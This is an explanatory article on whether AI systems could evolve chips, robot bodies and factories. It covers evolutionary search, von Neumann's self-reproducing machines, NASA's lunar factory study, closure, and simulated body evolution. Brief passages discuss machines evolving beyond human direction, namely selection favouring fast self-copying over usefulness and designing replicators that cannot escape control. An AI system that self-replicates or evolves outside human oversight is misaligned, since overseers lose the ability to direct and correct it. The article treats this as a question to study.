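# Could AI systems evolve their own physical hardware, and what would it take?

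## What machine evolution of hardware would involve

Machine evolution of hardware means improving physical machines by repeated variation and selection. A designer, human or automated, makes several versions of a machine, tests them, keeps the better ones and varies those again. Engineers have used this method in computer simulations for decades to design things such as satellite antennas and the programs that steer robots. It is not yet known whether AI systems could apply it to the machines they run on or act through (chips, robot bodies and the factories that make them), or how much of the work people would still have to do.

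Whether AI systems could evolve their own hardware depends on which of three abilities is meant: designing better machines, building them without people, or selecting the winners without a human. Design is the furthest along. Software already designs simple robot bodies that work once people build them, and AI systems have contributed to the design of commercial chips. Building machines without people is only partly possible, because automated production still relies on components, materials and repairs from outside. Selection without a human is routine inside a computer, where a program compares scores, but rare among physical machines. Nobody has yet combined all three abilities in hardware of practical use.

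Building hardware and improving its design are separate abilities. A factory that assembled copies of its own robots from a fixed plan would need no people to build them, but it would not improve them, while a program could design excellent chips for years and still rely on a conventional factory to make them. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (Eiben, 2021) sorts evolving robot systems into four types, according to whether people take part in reproduction and whether they take part in selection. If people took part in both, a team might breed inspection robots for rain forests by testing them in a mock-up garden. If people took part in neither, a production facility on another planet would build robots from a store of ready-made processors, motors and cameras, or from the local soil and atmosphere, and the robots that coped would "mate". Eiben wrote in 2021 that nobody had built a complete physical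 system of evolving robots, and that the nearest attempts used robots too simple for any real task.

### The conditions for evolution by selection

Evolution by selection does not require living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes in a 1978 version. Individuals differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction). A machine's successors inherit its description, meaning the stored instructions from which someone or something builds it. A description may be a string of numbers, a design file or code.

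| Condition | Chip | Robot body | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Circuits with different logic or layout | Bodies with different limbs, joints or materials | Plants with different equipment, floor plans or process settings |
| Inheritance | The next chip starts from the last one's design files | The new body's file copies the old one, with changes | The new plant follows the old plant's plans, settings and software |
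| Differences in reproduction | The better circuit goes into more chips, or becomes the basis of more successors | A workshop builds more bodies from the better file | The better plant gives rise to more plants of its kind |

Chips and robot bodies do not copy themselves; separate factories make them. Only a factory could come close to self-replication, in which a machine, or a set of machines together, makes a working copy of itself. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that this is possible in principle for a machine that carries a description of itself. Inheritance is also weakest in factories, because much of what makes a factory work well may never be recorded in its plans.

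That weakness matters because all three conditions can hold without the population changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument for this by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Suppose some high-yield factories have many successors, built from plans that leave out whatever caused the high yield, while other high-yield factories have faithful successors but very few of them. High-yield factories then have more successors on average, and successors resemble their parents on average, yet yields need not rise. Okasha requires a positive covariance between the number of successors a parent has and the average trait of those successors, meaning that the two tend to rise together.

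The variation does not have to be random. A robot that learns a better gait could write it into the description its successors receive, which animals cannot do with their genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* lists this inheritance of acquired traits and improvement by deliberate design as two of the reasons AI systems could evolve faster than organisms. So the billions of years that natural evolution took are a poor guide to how long machines would need.

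Something must also determine which variants leave successors. In breeding, people choose them. In ecological selection, the outcome depends only on differences in survival and copying, as when robots that get stuck in ditches build no more robots. Many systems fall between the two, because people write a scoring rule once and a program applies it thousands of times. Eiben treats such pre-programmed selection as compatible with a system that runs without human assistance. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defines a "breeder" scenario as one where humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and pre-programmed selection would usually still count as breeding under that definition. Eiben's division is more useful for estimating how much labour a system saves, while the definition in *Evolvable AI* is more useful for judging who sets the system's direction.

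### One search, step by step

Evolutionary search makes variants of a design, scores them, keeps the better ones and varies those again. A variant's score is called its fitness. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, illustrates this loop with a four-legged robot whose upper and lower leg segments change length. This section uses a simpler robot, described by just four numbers, the lengths of its legs in centimetres.

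Let fitness be the distance the robot walks in a short simulated trial. To keep the arithmetic checkable, suppose that the ideal length for every leg is 12 cm and that the distance, also in centimetres, is

score = 100 − [(L₁ − 12)² + (L₂ − 12)² + (L₃ − 12)² + (L₄ − 12)²].

The search program has no access to this formula. It submits four leg lengths and gets back one number. It starts with four random robots, A to D, and keeps the best two. It then makes one copy of each survivor with a mutation, a random change of 2 cm in one leg, to bring the population back to four.

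| Generation | Robot | Leg lengths (cm) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 36 | Discard |
| Start | B | 10, 7, 9, 12 | 62 | Keep |
| Start | C | 14, 15, 9, 10 | 74 | Keep |
| Start | D | 6, 11, 13, 8 | 46 | Discard |
| 1 | B | 10, 7, 9, 12 | 62 | Discard |
| 1 | C | 14, 15, 9, 10 | 74 | Keep |
| 1 | E (from C) | 14, 15, 11, 10 | 82 | Keep |
| 1 | F (from B) | 8, 7, 9, 12 | 50 | Discard |
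| 2 | C | 14, 15, 9, 10 | 74 | Discard |
| 2 | E | 14, 15, 11, 10 | 82 | Keep |
| 2 | G (from E) | 14, 13, 11, 10 | 90 | Keep |
| 2 | H (from C) | 16, 15, 9, 10 | 62 | Discard |

The best score rises from 74 to 82 to 90, and the average from 54.5 to 67 to 77. Two of the four mutations made the robot worse, which used up two tests but did no lasting harm. Losing B mattered more, because its last leg had exactly the right length. Many searches guard against such losses by recombining parents. Here, a robot with E's first three legs and B's last one would have scored 86.

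A robot has a body and a controller, the program that moves it, and *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) argues that the evolution of robots should cover both. A mutation may give the body a joint that the inherited controller has no commands for, and even a small change of shape can make an old gait useless. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that design bodies and controllers together, describes the usual remedy as one loop inside another. In its worked example, eight numbers give the width and height of each leg segment of a simulated two-legged walker. The outer loop evolves those numbers, and for each new body the inner loop trains a controller by trial and error before the body is scored, because even a good body would score badly with an untrained controller.

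### Other sources of new designs

Random mutation is the crudest way to get a new design. Gradient methods instead calculate how a small change in each number would affect the score, then adjust all the numbers at once in the direction that improves it. For robot C, the slopes of the toy formula are −4, −6, +6 and +4, so the first two legs should shrink and the last two should grow. Changing each leg's length by a quarter of its slope gives lengths of 13, 13.5, 10.5 and 11 cm and a score of 93.5, which is higher in one step than mutation reached in two generations.

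Following slopes requires a simulator that can calculate them. Such simulators exist, and Wang and colleagues report that they need far fewer tests and can handle bodies with thousands of elements. Wang and colleagues also report that accurate models of this kind remain limited for contact, fluids and soft materials, and that the methods often need a smooth range of designs. The number of legs, for example, can't change smoothly from four to five. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it still works where the score jumps, is noisy or has several separate peaks.

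A language model can also propose changes. In LASeR, one of the systems in the survey, the model receives a summary of the search so far and proposes new bodies for soft robots built from blocks. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, does something similar with computer code, including code for circuits. Given the scores of A to D, such a model might suggest four equal legs of 11 cm, worth 96 points, because equal legs are common engineering practice. It might also suggest legs too heavy for any motor to lift. Wang and colleagues warn that these proposals are not guaranteed to be feasible or physically consistent, so the test is still necessary.

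All three methods can serve the same loop because it needs only a candidate, a test and a rule for what to keep. It doesn't matter where a new description came from. Researchers already mix the methods, using mutation or a language model to change the body and a gradient method to train the controller. Strictly speaking, a single design improved by a gradient method undergoes no selection, since it has no rivals. Selection begins when several designs compete to be the starting point of the next round. The choice of method affects how many tests each improvement takes, which in hardware largely determines whether the search is practical.

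### From software to matter

A search that tests 1,000 bodies in each of 100 generations requires 100,000 tests. If a simulated test takes ten seconds, 100 processors can finish the search in under three hours. A workshop that built and tested one robot a day would need about 274 years. Controller training narrows the difference because it often takes days for complex tasks, but adding processors shortens that time. Copying a design file takes almost no resources, whereas every physical variant uses material and machine time, including the half that are discarded immediately. Physical tests also can't run faster than real time.

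Actual experiments show the same disparity. In one that Winfield describes, researchers evolved the tails of swimming robots in a water tank and made each new tail by hand. They used a population of three for ten generations, a total of 30 descriptions. Another experiment, which evolved only the behaviour of robots that gather food tokens, used a population of 1,000 for 300 generations, a total of 300,000. Eiben says building a new generation of the swimming robots takes days to weeks, and regards the number of tests that evolution needs as the main worry about the whole idea.

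Evolving designs in simulation and building only the winner saves resources. Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), a summary of a talk by Winfield, reported that fewer than a handful of physical robots had evolved bodies, and that as far as Winfield knew, all of them had been made this way. The drawback is the reality gap, the loss of performance when a design that works in simulation is built. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) attributes it to the abstractions and approximations in every simulator. In reality, friction varies from floor to floor, motors respond late, and printed parts come out slightly wrong.

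If every toy robot walked 20% less far on a real floor than in simulation, G would still beat E and the search would have kept the right one. The search can pick the wrong robot when the order changes, for example because G's legs slip on a floor that the simulator treated as rough. Engineers can reduce this risk by varying friction, weight and other settings during the simulated trials, so that a design which depends on one exact value scores badly. The 2025 survey reports that many projects have overcome the gap between simulation and reality with such techniques, though it still ranks the problem among the most pressing in robotics. The gap is probably harder to close for evolved bodies than for new controllers on an existing robot, because engineers can measure an existing robot before they simulate it.

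Closure is the share of a system's own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply for itself. A printer that makes its own brackets but needs bought motors has some closure, though counting parts overstates it because the printer has many more brackets than motors. The same items tend to be hard to make each time. Eiben notes that a 3D printer cannot produce high-quality motors and logic boards, so people or an assembly line must add them. *Evolution of Things* (Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues, 2011) had earlier distinguished between assembling robots from a stock of finished modules, which experimenters had achieved, and copying the modules themselves, which it called unsolved "even in principle".

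Generation time, the time from one tested design to its tested successor, limits how fast machines can improve. It is different from doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines, or an automated economy, takes to double. Either can be short while the other is long. For example, a stock of machines can double every year without any change in design.

Selection can favour designs because they copy themselves faster. For example, two designs of self-copying factory might each build two successors and then shut down, with one design taking a year and the other taking two. After four years, one factory of the fast design would have become 16, and one of the slow design would have become 4, even though every factory built the same number of successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar case as a counterexample to Lewontin's conditions. Without people doing the selecting,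 evolution could therefore favour machines that copy themselves quickly over machines that do what people want.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The theory of self-copying machines can prove that there is no logical obstacle, but it does not specify what parts would be needed or what they would cost. Simulations can show that a search finds good bodies under the simulator's own physics. Laboratory experiments with real circuits and robots can establish whether those bodies work, but only for the small devices tested, and usually with a person supplying the parts. Experiments with machines that copy or repair themselves provide evidence about construction, but interpreting them requires knowing how finished the parts were at the start.

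A production chip that contains an AI-designed circuit is strong evidence about design but not about construction, because an existing factory made it. Reports from robot factories are evidence about construction rather than design. They show which tasks machines perform on a production line, though a company's robot count does not measure closure. Economic estimates of doubling time are calculated from assumed costs and an assumed degree of automation, so they can be no more reliable than those assumptions. Arguments from evolutionary biology concern selection without people, and they rely on analogies with organisms and digital evolution because no population of self-copying factories or robots exists in the wild yet.

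## Theory of machines that build copies of themselves

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann showed how to avoid two apparent logical obstacles to a machine building a complete copy of itself. The first is that machine tools are usually more complicated than the things they make, so each generation of self-made machines ought to be simpler than the last. The second is that a machine that works from a plan needs a plan of itself, and because that plan is part of the machine, it seems to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

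### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann's machine has three working parts and carries a passive description, which he pictured as a long chain of rigid pieces encoding ones and zeros.

- The constructor, A, takes the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any description and makes further copies of it.
- The controller, C, switches on B and A in turn, attaches a description to the finished machine and cuts the two loose.

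None of these parts can reproduce by itself. The combination can, provided the description it carries is a description of A, B and C.

| Step | Machines | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| B copies the description | 1 | 3 |
| A builds a second machine, using up one description | 2 | 2 |
| C attaches a description to the new machine and releases it | 2 | 2 |

In von Neumann's own version, B leaves only two descriptions. The parent then gives its last one to the offspring and can't reproduce again. Burks pointed out that a third copy solves this, as in the table.

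The machine uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, turning each entry into a part in a particular place. The copier duplicates the entries one by one without interpreting them, as a photocopier duplicates a page of text.

Von Neumann's machine avoids an infinite regress by copying its description without interpreting it. Suppose the machine has 1,000 parts and its description needs ten symbols for each, or 10,000 symbols. If the description also had to specify its own symbols, at ten symbols each, it would need 100,000 more, then a million more to specify those, and so on. Instead, the description covers only A, B and C. The offspring gets its description from the copier, which follows the same simple rule however long the description is. The definition also avoids circularity, because von Neumann defined A, B and C for any machine before he chose the machine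 made of A, B and C as the one to build.

Living cells reproduce by the same logic. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins and separately copies the DNA for its offspring (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). Von Neumann gave his lectures more than three years before biologists worked out the structure of DNA.

A machine could also copy itself by inspecting its own parts instead of following a stored description. Freitas and Gilbreath report that a later theorist, Laing, designed a machine that first builds a small analyser. The analyser moves over the machine and reports the type and position of every part, and the machine uses this information to build a copy. The copy would inherit any changes to its parent, including damage as well as improvements. Freitas and Gilbreath recommend von Neumann's method, which uses a stored description, for real machines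 because it is less complex.

### How changes are inherited

Von Neumann then added a fourth part, D, which can be any device the machine makes in addition to copying itself. If D is a drill, the description covers A, B, C and the drill, and every copy includes a drill. The effect of a random change depends on where it falls.

| Location of the change | Usual result |
|---|---|
| In the working parts A, B or C | The machine fails to copy itself completely |
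| In the description of A, B or C | The offspring is sterile |
| In the description of D | The offspring has a different drill, and so do its descendants |

The last case makes evolution possible because the constructor builds the altered drill and the copier passes on the altered description without correcting it. Von Neumann thought inheritable mutation was so important that he proposed including it in the definition of self-reproduction, which would then exclude growing crystals. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes him as interested in reproduction and evolution mainly as ways to get complex machines that could solve real problems.

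Von Neumann's scheme satisfies the condition of inheritance, but it does not guarantee improvement. The last of his five questions about such machines was whether they could progress from simple and inefficient types to complicated and efficient ones. He promised positive answers on construction and self-reproduction, but said that the question about evolution needed a clearer formulation, particularly of "efficiency". The copying machinery is also hard to improve through random mutation, since most random changes to it leave the machine unable to reproduce. A human or AI designer could avoid many of these failures by testing a new constructor in simulation before writing it into the machine's description.

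Machines that copy themselves don't automatically evolve either. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, discuss how to design replicators that cannot evolve out of human control. They note that von Neumann's machine had to be able to build a wide range of other machines, and to survive some mutations, because he was studying how complexity grows. A replicator with a narrower purpose could do without those abilities. Protecting its instructions from change might not be enough to prevent evolution, though. Freitas and Merkle include the example of a lever arm with a defect that reappears in every arm it helps to make, so the defect would pass from one generation to the next even if the instructions stayed the same.

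### The complexity threshold

In von Neumann's scheme, machines can also build machines more complicated than themselves, contrary to the apparent rule that they can make only simpler ones. If A, B and C receive a description that includes D, they build a machine with more parts than they have. He concluded that there must be a threshold of complexity above which a machine can build others at least as complicated as itself, and those can do the same, while machines below it can build only simpler things.

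Von Neumann guessed that the threshold was "in the millions" of parts, for machines made from one or two dozen types of simple part, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also said that the idea would remain vague until someone defined complexity properly, so the threshold is best treated as a conjecture.

Any such number depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of finished industrial robots that each lack only a fuse. The first robot "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour, which is a trivial achievement because almost all the complexity is in the supplies. A machine at the other extreme could build itself from a cloud of mixed atoms. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difficulty by the length of the shortest program that can do the copying. They give about a million bits for von Neumann's machine in its mathematical form, and no more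 than about a trillion for a factory that starts from lunar soil. A trillion bits (125 gigabytes) was a very large memory in 1980, but storing a description of that size is no longer a serious obstacle.

### Where the proof applies

Von Neumann worked on two versions of the machine, only one of which supports a rigorous proof. He described the earlier version, now known as the kinematic model, in 1948. In it, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts, picks them up, identifies them and joins them. Burks reconstructed eight kinds of part from notes and memories of the lectures: four that process signals, a rigid girder, a muscle, a welding device and a cutting device. Von Neumann left fuel, energy and mechanical force for later. He also took the parts as given, and told his audience that this had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half.

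The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a setting easier to analyse. In the resulting cellular automaton, space is an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and fixed rules determine its next state from its current state and those of its four neighbours. The machine is a pattern on this grid. It extends an arm of active squares into an empty region and sets the squares there to the required states, one after another, until they form a second machine. Von Neumann worked on the design in 1952 and 1953 but did not finish it, and Burks supplied the remaining steps.

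The proof holds for that grid, where building a part means changing the state of a square. Nothing has to be mined, lifted or held in place. Freitas and Gilbreath list other differences from real construction. All squares change at the same instant, however far apart they are. The constructor has to assume that its building site is empty because it has no general way to check. It also can't inspect another machine properly, which severely limits repair. A stray signal can easily disrupt it. The cellular model shows that self-copying is logically possible. The kinematic model is closer to a real machine, but it is a sketch rather than a proof.

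### NASA's self-replicating lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group spent about ten weeks working out how a factory might copy itself from lunar soil. In its main design, a 100-metric-ton "seed" lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Freitas and Gilbreath give rough masses for the seed's eight subsystems.

| Subsystem | Task | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Helps mobile robots find their position | 1 |
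| Paving robots | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements from the soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Turns materials into parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, joins them and makes repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
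| Total | | 63–146 |

The group started by assuming the mass of 100 tons and the replication time of one year. It chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much, and partly because some of the equipment would have been hard to shrink further. It then checked whether a factory of that size could plausibly make 100 tons of its own components in a year. The table's total is consistent with the target, but the range is wide. The low estimate for fabrication can't include a chip plant, which *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, puts at 7 tons.

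The projected growth is also slower than "one year" suggests, because each working year in the study's growth table takes two calendar years. After a first working year of setting up, the number of factories doubles every working year and reaches 512 after ten working years, or twenty calendar years. If all the factories instead worked together on each new one, so that each addition started contributing sooner, there would be 12,367 by then. Both figures leave out breakdowns and shortages.

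The appendix on fabrication shows how much the design relied on averages. At an assumed 100 grams per part, the seed would have about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds. Four processes would make most of them: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, extruding fibres and cutting with lasers. To finish in a year, the casting robot would need to prepare a mould about every 30 seconds, with almost no downtime.

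The NASA group was less definite about which parts the factory could not make than later summaries imply. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a plant could supply 90–96% of what it needed. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts" because the system needs small amounts of them and can't make them itself. Freitas and Gilbreath name microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group nevertheless aimed for 100% of materials, parts and energy, and included on-site chip-making in the plan. The group did not require the factory to run without guidance from Earth.

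The group did not show that the factory could reach that goal. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* states that a rigorous demonstration would require listing every part and proving that the factory could make enough of each. The appendix estimates that this would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system. It instead argues that the goal is plausible because the factory could make the general classes of parts found in ordinary machines, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes.

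The lunar factory design also did not include evolution by selection. In a conference paper on the same factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) expected later factories to differ from the first because people would improve the design remotely. People would still design the machines, but none would need to be on site to build them.

Freitas and Gilbreath proposed reaching the full factory in four phases. In the first, a robot would build a working copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to build another. In the second, the robot would also make other useful products. In the third, it would make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, it would prepare those materials from ore and soil. They expected the last two phases to be much harder than the first two. More recently, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes launching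 a seed of only 10 tonnes, which would grow to 100 tonnes before it began to copy itself.

### The value of closure

Closure can be expressed as a fraction, c, of each copy that the system makes for itself. A copy with a mass of one ton then needs 1 − c tons of imports. Dividing output by imports gives the number of tons that each imported ton supports:

output per ton of imports = 1 / (1 − c).

| Closure | Imports for a 100-ton copy | Output per ton of imports |
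|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 tons | 1 ton |
| 50% | 50 tons | 2 tons |
| 90% | 10 tons | 10 tons |
| 96% | 4 tons | 25 tons |
| 99% | 1 ton | 100 tons |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 1,000 tons |

Each additional percentage point of closure adds more output than the last. Going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.04 tons of output per imported ton, while going from 98% to 99% adds 50 tons. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer, Friedman, who made the same calculation for solar cells on the Moon and found that 96% closure would cut the mass sent from Earth by a factor of 25.

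Incomplete closure also prevents sustained doubling unless imports double too. If Earth sends ten tons a year, factories with 90% closure can add one 100-ton factory each year, and those with 99% closure can add ten. In both cases, the number of factories eventually rises by a fixed amount each year.

A figure based on mass can be too favourable, because vitamin parts are light and expensive. Suppose a factory makes 99% of a robot's mass, but the imported 1% accounts for half its cost. Applied to cost, the formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, so a fixed import budget would pay for twice as many robots, not 100 times as many.

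Closure also covers energy and control, which Freitas and Gilbreath assess separately from materials. A factory could make all its own parts and still depend on people to run it.

### Why the last per cent is the hardest

Every machine that a factory adds in order to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may require still more machines. Freitas and Gilbreath give a condition for this process to end: each part must require, on average, less than one new part that the factory can't already make. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each kind requires r new kinds on average. The full list is then

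1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r).

The list ends at 2,000 kinds if r is 0.5 and at 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends.

Ordinary screws and brackets keep r low because one lathe or casting machine can make many kinds of them. Chips raise r because they require very pure materials and specialised optics, pumps and chemicals, much of which the factory would use for nothing else. Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, observes that many tons of equipment produce a few ounces of chips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1. They calculate that such equipment could produce its own weight in chips in about 24 days, so speed isn't the main difficulty, but the factory would also have to copy the equipment.

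Bearings and precision tools are difficult to make because they must be so accurate. The plaster moulds in the NASA design would produce small parts accurate to within about 0.1 millimetres. A good ball bearing has to be round to about a thousandth of a millimetre, so it needs further grinding and measurement, and the machines that do this work need accurate bearings themselves.

The last few per cent of closure can also require processing far more raw material. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For three different mixes of elements, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for the lunar factory, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. They concluded that it might be cheaper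 to import the last 5–10%, and that a factory that had to supply all its own materials should use a small number of common elements.

Complete closure is possible on a large enough scale. Friedman points out that the factories of the United States, taken together, can produce more factories. However, those factories employ millions of people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating regardless of who controls it. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether machines could do the work without people. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

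### The range of possible designs

Self-copying machines can differ in many ways besides closure. Freitas and Merkle identify 137 design properties and group them into 12 dimensions.

| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Control of replication; information; materials and surroundings |
| Structure | Overall structure; passive parts; active subunits |
| Function | Energy; movement; the copying process |
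| Outputs | Performance; structure of products; ability to evolve |

This classification separates abilities that people often group under the phrase "self-replicating machine". The robot that inserts a fuse and the lunar factory both produce working copies, but they start from very different materials. A replicator might make only copies of itself, as a virus does, or make useful products as well. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the properties allow more than 10⁷⁰ combinations, of which engineers have explored very few.

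### Speed and reliability

Neither of von Neumann's models predicts how long a physical machine would take to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle compared the replication times of 126 species and 9 built or proposed artificial systems, and found that time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass. With mass in kilograms and time in seconds, their formula is t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^¼. It gives just under an hour for a typical bacterium and about ten years for a 100-ton machine, for which the NASA group assumed one year. Most of the data come from organisms, so the trend is weak evidence about factories, but it does show that the NASA group's assumption was ambitious.

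Reliability is a further problem for machines with many parts. If a factory had a one-in-a-million chance of installing each part incorrectly, a copy with a million parts would be flawless only about 37% of the time. Many faults would be harmless, but others would accumulate over generations unless the factory could find and repair them. Von Neumann said that no practical machine is completely reliable, and he planned but never completed a probabilistic model of self-reproduction. He did establish that self-copying and inheritable change are logically possible, but experiments are still needed to determine their cost, speed and reliability.

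## Simulation experiments that evolve robot bodies

Von Neumann showed that a machine's descendants can inherit changes to its description, but he did not show that these changes would lead to better machines. Researchers have mostly searched for better machines in simulation, where making a new body takes only computer time. In the best-known early attempt, in 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of rigid parts, varying their bodies and controllers in the same search.

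*Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (Strgar, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) compares that experiment with those of the next three decades. Sims used a population of 300, tried up to 30,000 designs with about 12 motors each, and built none of them. For most of the period since then, the largest searches tried about 100,000 designs. Many of those revisions may have changed only the controller, so the number of different bodies tried may have been smaller. In one run with 600,000 revisions, the winning body appeared within the first few hundred generations, and the rest of the run only improved its controller.

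### Why searches discard good bodies

Evolutionary searches often settle on a body early because they score each new body with a controller that fits the old one. Suppose a robot scores 10 and its offspring has an extra leg. The offspring scores 4 with the inherited controller, so the search discards it, even though it would score 14 once the controller had adapted to the new body. Offspring that barely differ from their parents lose fewer points, so they survive, and the population soon consists of near-copies.

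An inner learning loop should prevent this by letting each new body practise first. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen tested how much it helps in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026). They evolved simulated robots with up to 20 modules, made up of a head, rigid blocks and hinges that swung in a regular rhythm. Each robot's score was the distance it covered on rough ground in 30 simulated seconds. The population was 200, with 200 offspring in each generation.

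In half of the experiments, each new robot had 30 practice trials, enough on average to reach about half of its potential. In the other half, each robot had a single trial with its inherited controller. The experiments also compared keeping the best 200 robots from the parents and offspring combined with replacing all the parents. Each of the four combinations ran 12 times.

| Survival rule | No practice | No practice, then 500 trials at the end | Practice throughout |
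|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best | 8.81 | 11.10 | 12.77 |
| Replace all parents | 8.75 | 9.67 | 11.81 |

These are scores after 166 generations. Under the keep-the-best rule, training at the end closed more than half of the gap, so the scores had understated how good many of the evolved bodies were. Replacing all the parents kept the population more varied but somewhat reduced its performance.

However, the comparison is uneven because the robots that practised used 30 times as many trials. When de Bruin and colleagues compared the methods at the same number of trials, the advantage of practice was no longer statistically significant. The search without practice caught up after 500,000 trials, which took 2,500 generations.

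In simulation, the number of trials matters most, because running them takes most of the effort and generating a new body takes almost none. In a workshop, the number of bodies matters most, because building them takes far more effort than testing them. Practice would help far more there, because the search without it needed 500,000 bodies to catch up, while 166 generations with practice needed about 33,000.

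### How much practice is enough

Too little practice introduces a bias of its own. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, separate two properties of a body: the best performance it can reach with a fully trained controller, A, and the speed at which training approaches that ceiling, α. They model performance after C rounds of training as

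performance = A × tanh(αC / 3,000),

where tanh is a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. Two invented bodies show the problem. The fast learner has A = 6 and α = 5, and the slow learner has A = 8 and α = 2.

| Rounds of training | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 3,000 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

One set of simulation experiments evolved soft robots on a grid of five by five blocks, where each block, or voxel, was empty, rigid, soft, or one of two kinds of muscle. A search that stops training at 1,000 rounds, a common choice, can keep a fast learner over a body that would perform better with more training. Among 250 of the best bodies in a carrying task, the correlation between learning speed and peak performance was only 0.05. Shorter training produced populations that learned faster but had lower peak performance and less variety.

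The finding also casts doubt on a 2021 result from Gupta and colleagues, who reported that bodies learned faster as they evolved. Many researchers took this as a general tendency of evolution. Song and colleagues attribute the trend to training that ended too early, since it largely disappeared when they trained every controller for 3,000 rounds.

Training every robot that long takes a lot of computation, so a method called AdaControl adds training only when the bias toward fast learners appears. It trains each robot for 500 rounds, ranks the population, and estimates how fast each robot learns. If the provisional survivors learn more than 10% faster than the population as a whole, every robot trains for another 100 rounds and the method ranks them again, up to a limit of 2,000 rounds. In three tasks, AdaControl used 65–81% less training than the full 3,000 rounds and found bodies of comparable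 quality. A stricter threshold used more training and, in two of the tasks, reduced variety, possibly because unusual bodies can't survive by luck when the rankings are nearly perfect. These results come from small simulated robots, with five runs per setting.

### "Instant evolution"

Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, replaced trial and error with gradients. They started with a simulated soft slab, 20 by 14 cm, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. The simulator ran it for about one second and measured its speed. It then worked backwards through the movement to calculate how each muscle's position and each hole's position and size had affected that speed. The program adjusted all of them at once and ran the simulation again.

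The first design bounced in place, but after the program revised it nine times, it moved at half its body length per second. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Instant Evolution*, the whole process took 26 seconds on a laptop. In 100 runs from different random slabs, the final designs averaged 0.45 body lengths per second, so the result did not depend on a lucky start. The average fell to 0.31 when the program could change only the shape, and to 0.08 when it could reposition only the muscles. Most of the final designs had two or three legs, although nothing in the program specified legs.

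The researchers then built the design from the first run. They printed moulds, cast the body in silicone at a quarter of the simulated size, and pumped air in and out of it in place of the muscles. It walked significantly further than a cast of the random starting slab. The test conditions were favourable, with cornstarch on the floor to match the friction in the simulator and two rails to keep the robot straight. People did the casting, gluing and trimming, so the 26 seconds cover only the design.

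Each design had exactly one successor and no rivals, so this was not evolution in Lewontin's sense. Matthews and colleagues contrast the method with evolutionary algorithms, and the review *Bio-Inspired Optimization in Soft Robot Design* similarly separates gradient-based from "bio-inspired" methods. Sam Kriegman, who led the project, chose the phrase "instant evolution" because the program compresses a long process of trial and error.

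The method also avoided mismatched controllers, because the muscles followed a fixed rhythm and there was no controller to retrain. Strgar and colleagues identify two other limits in their later study from the same laboratory. Following a slope leads to whatever good design lies near the random start, and motors, gears and batteries come in whole units that a program can't vary smoothly.

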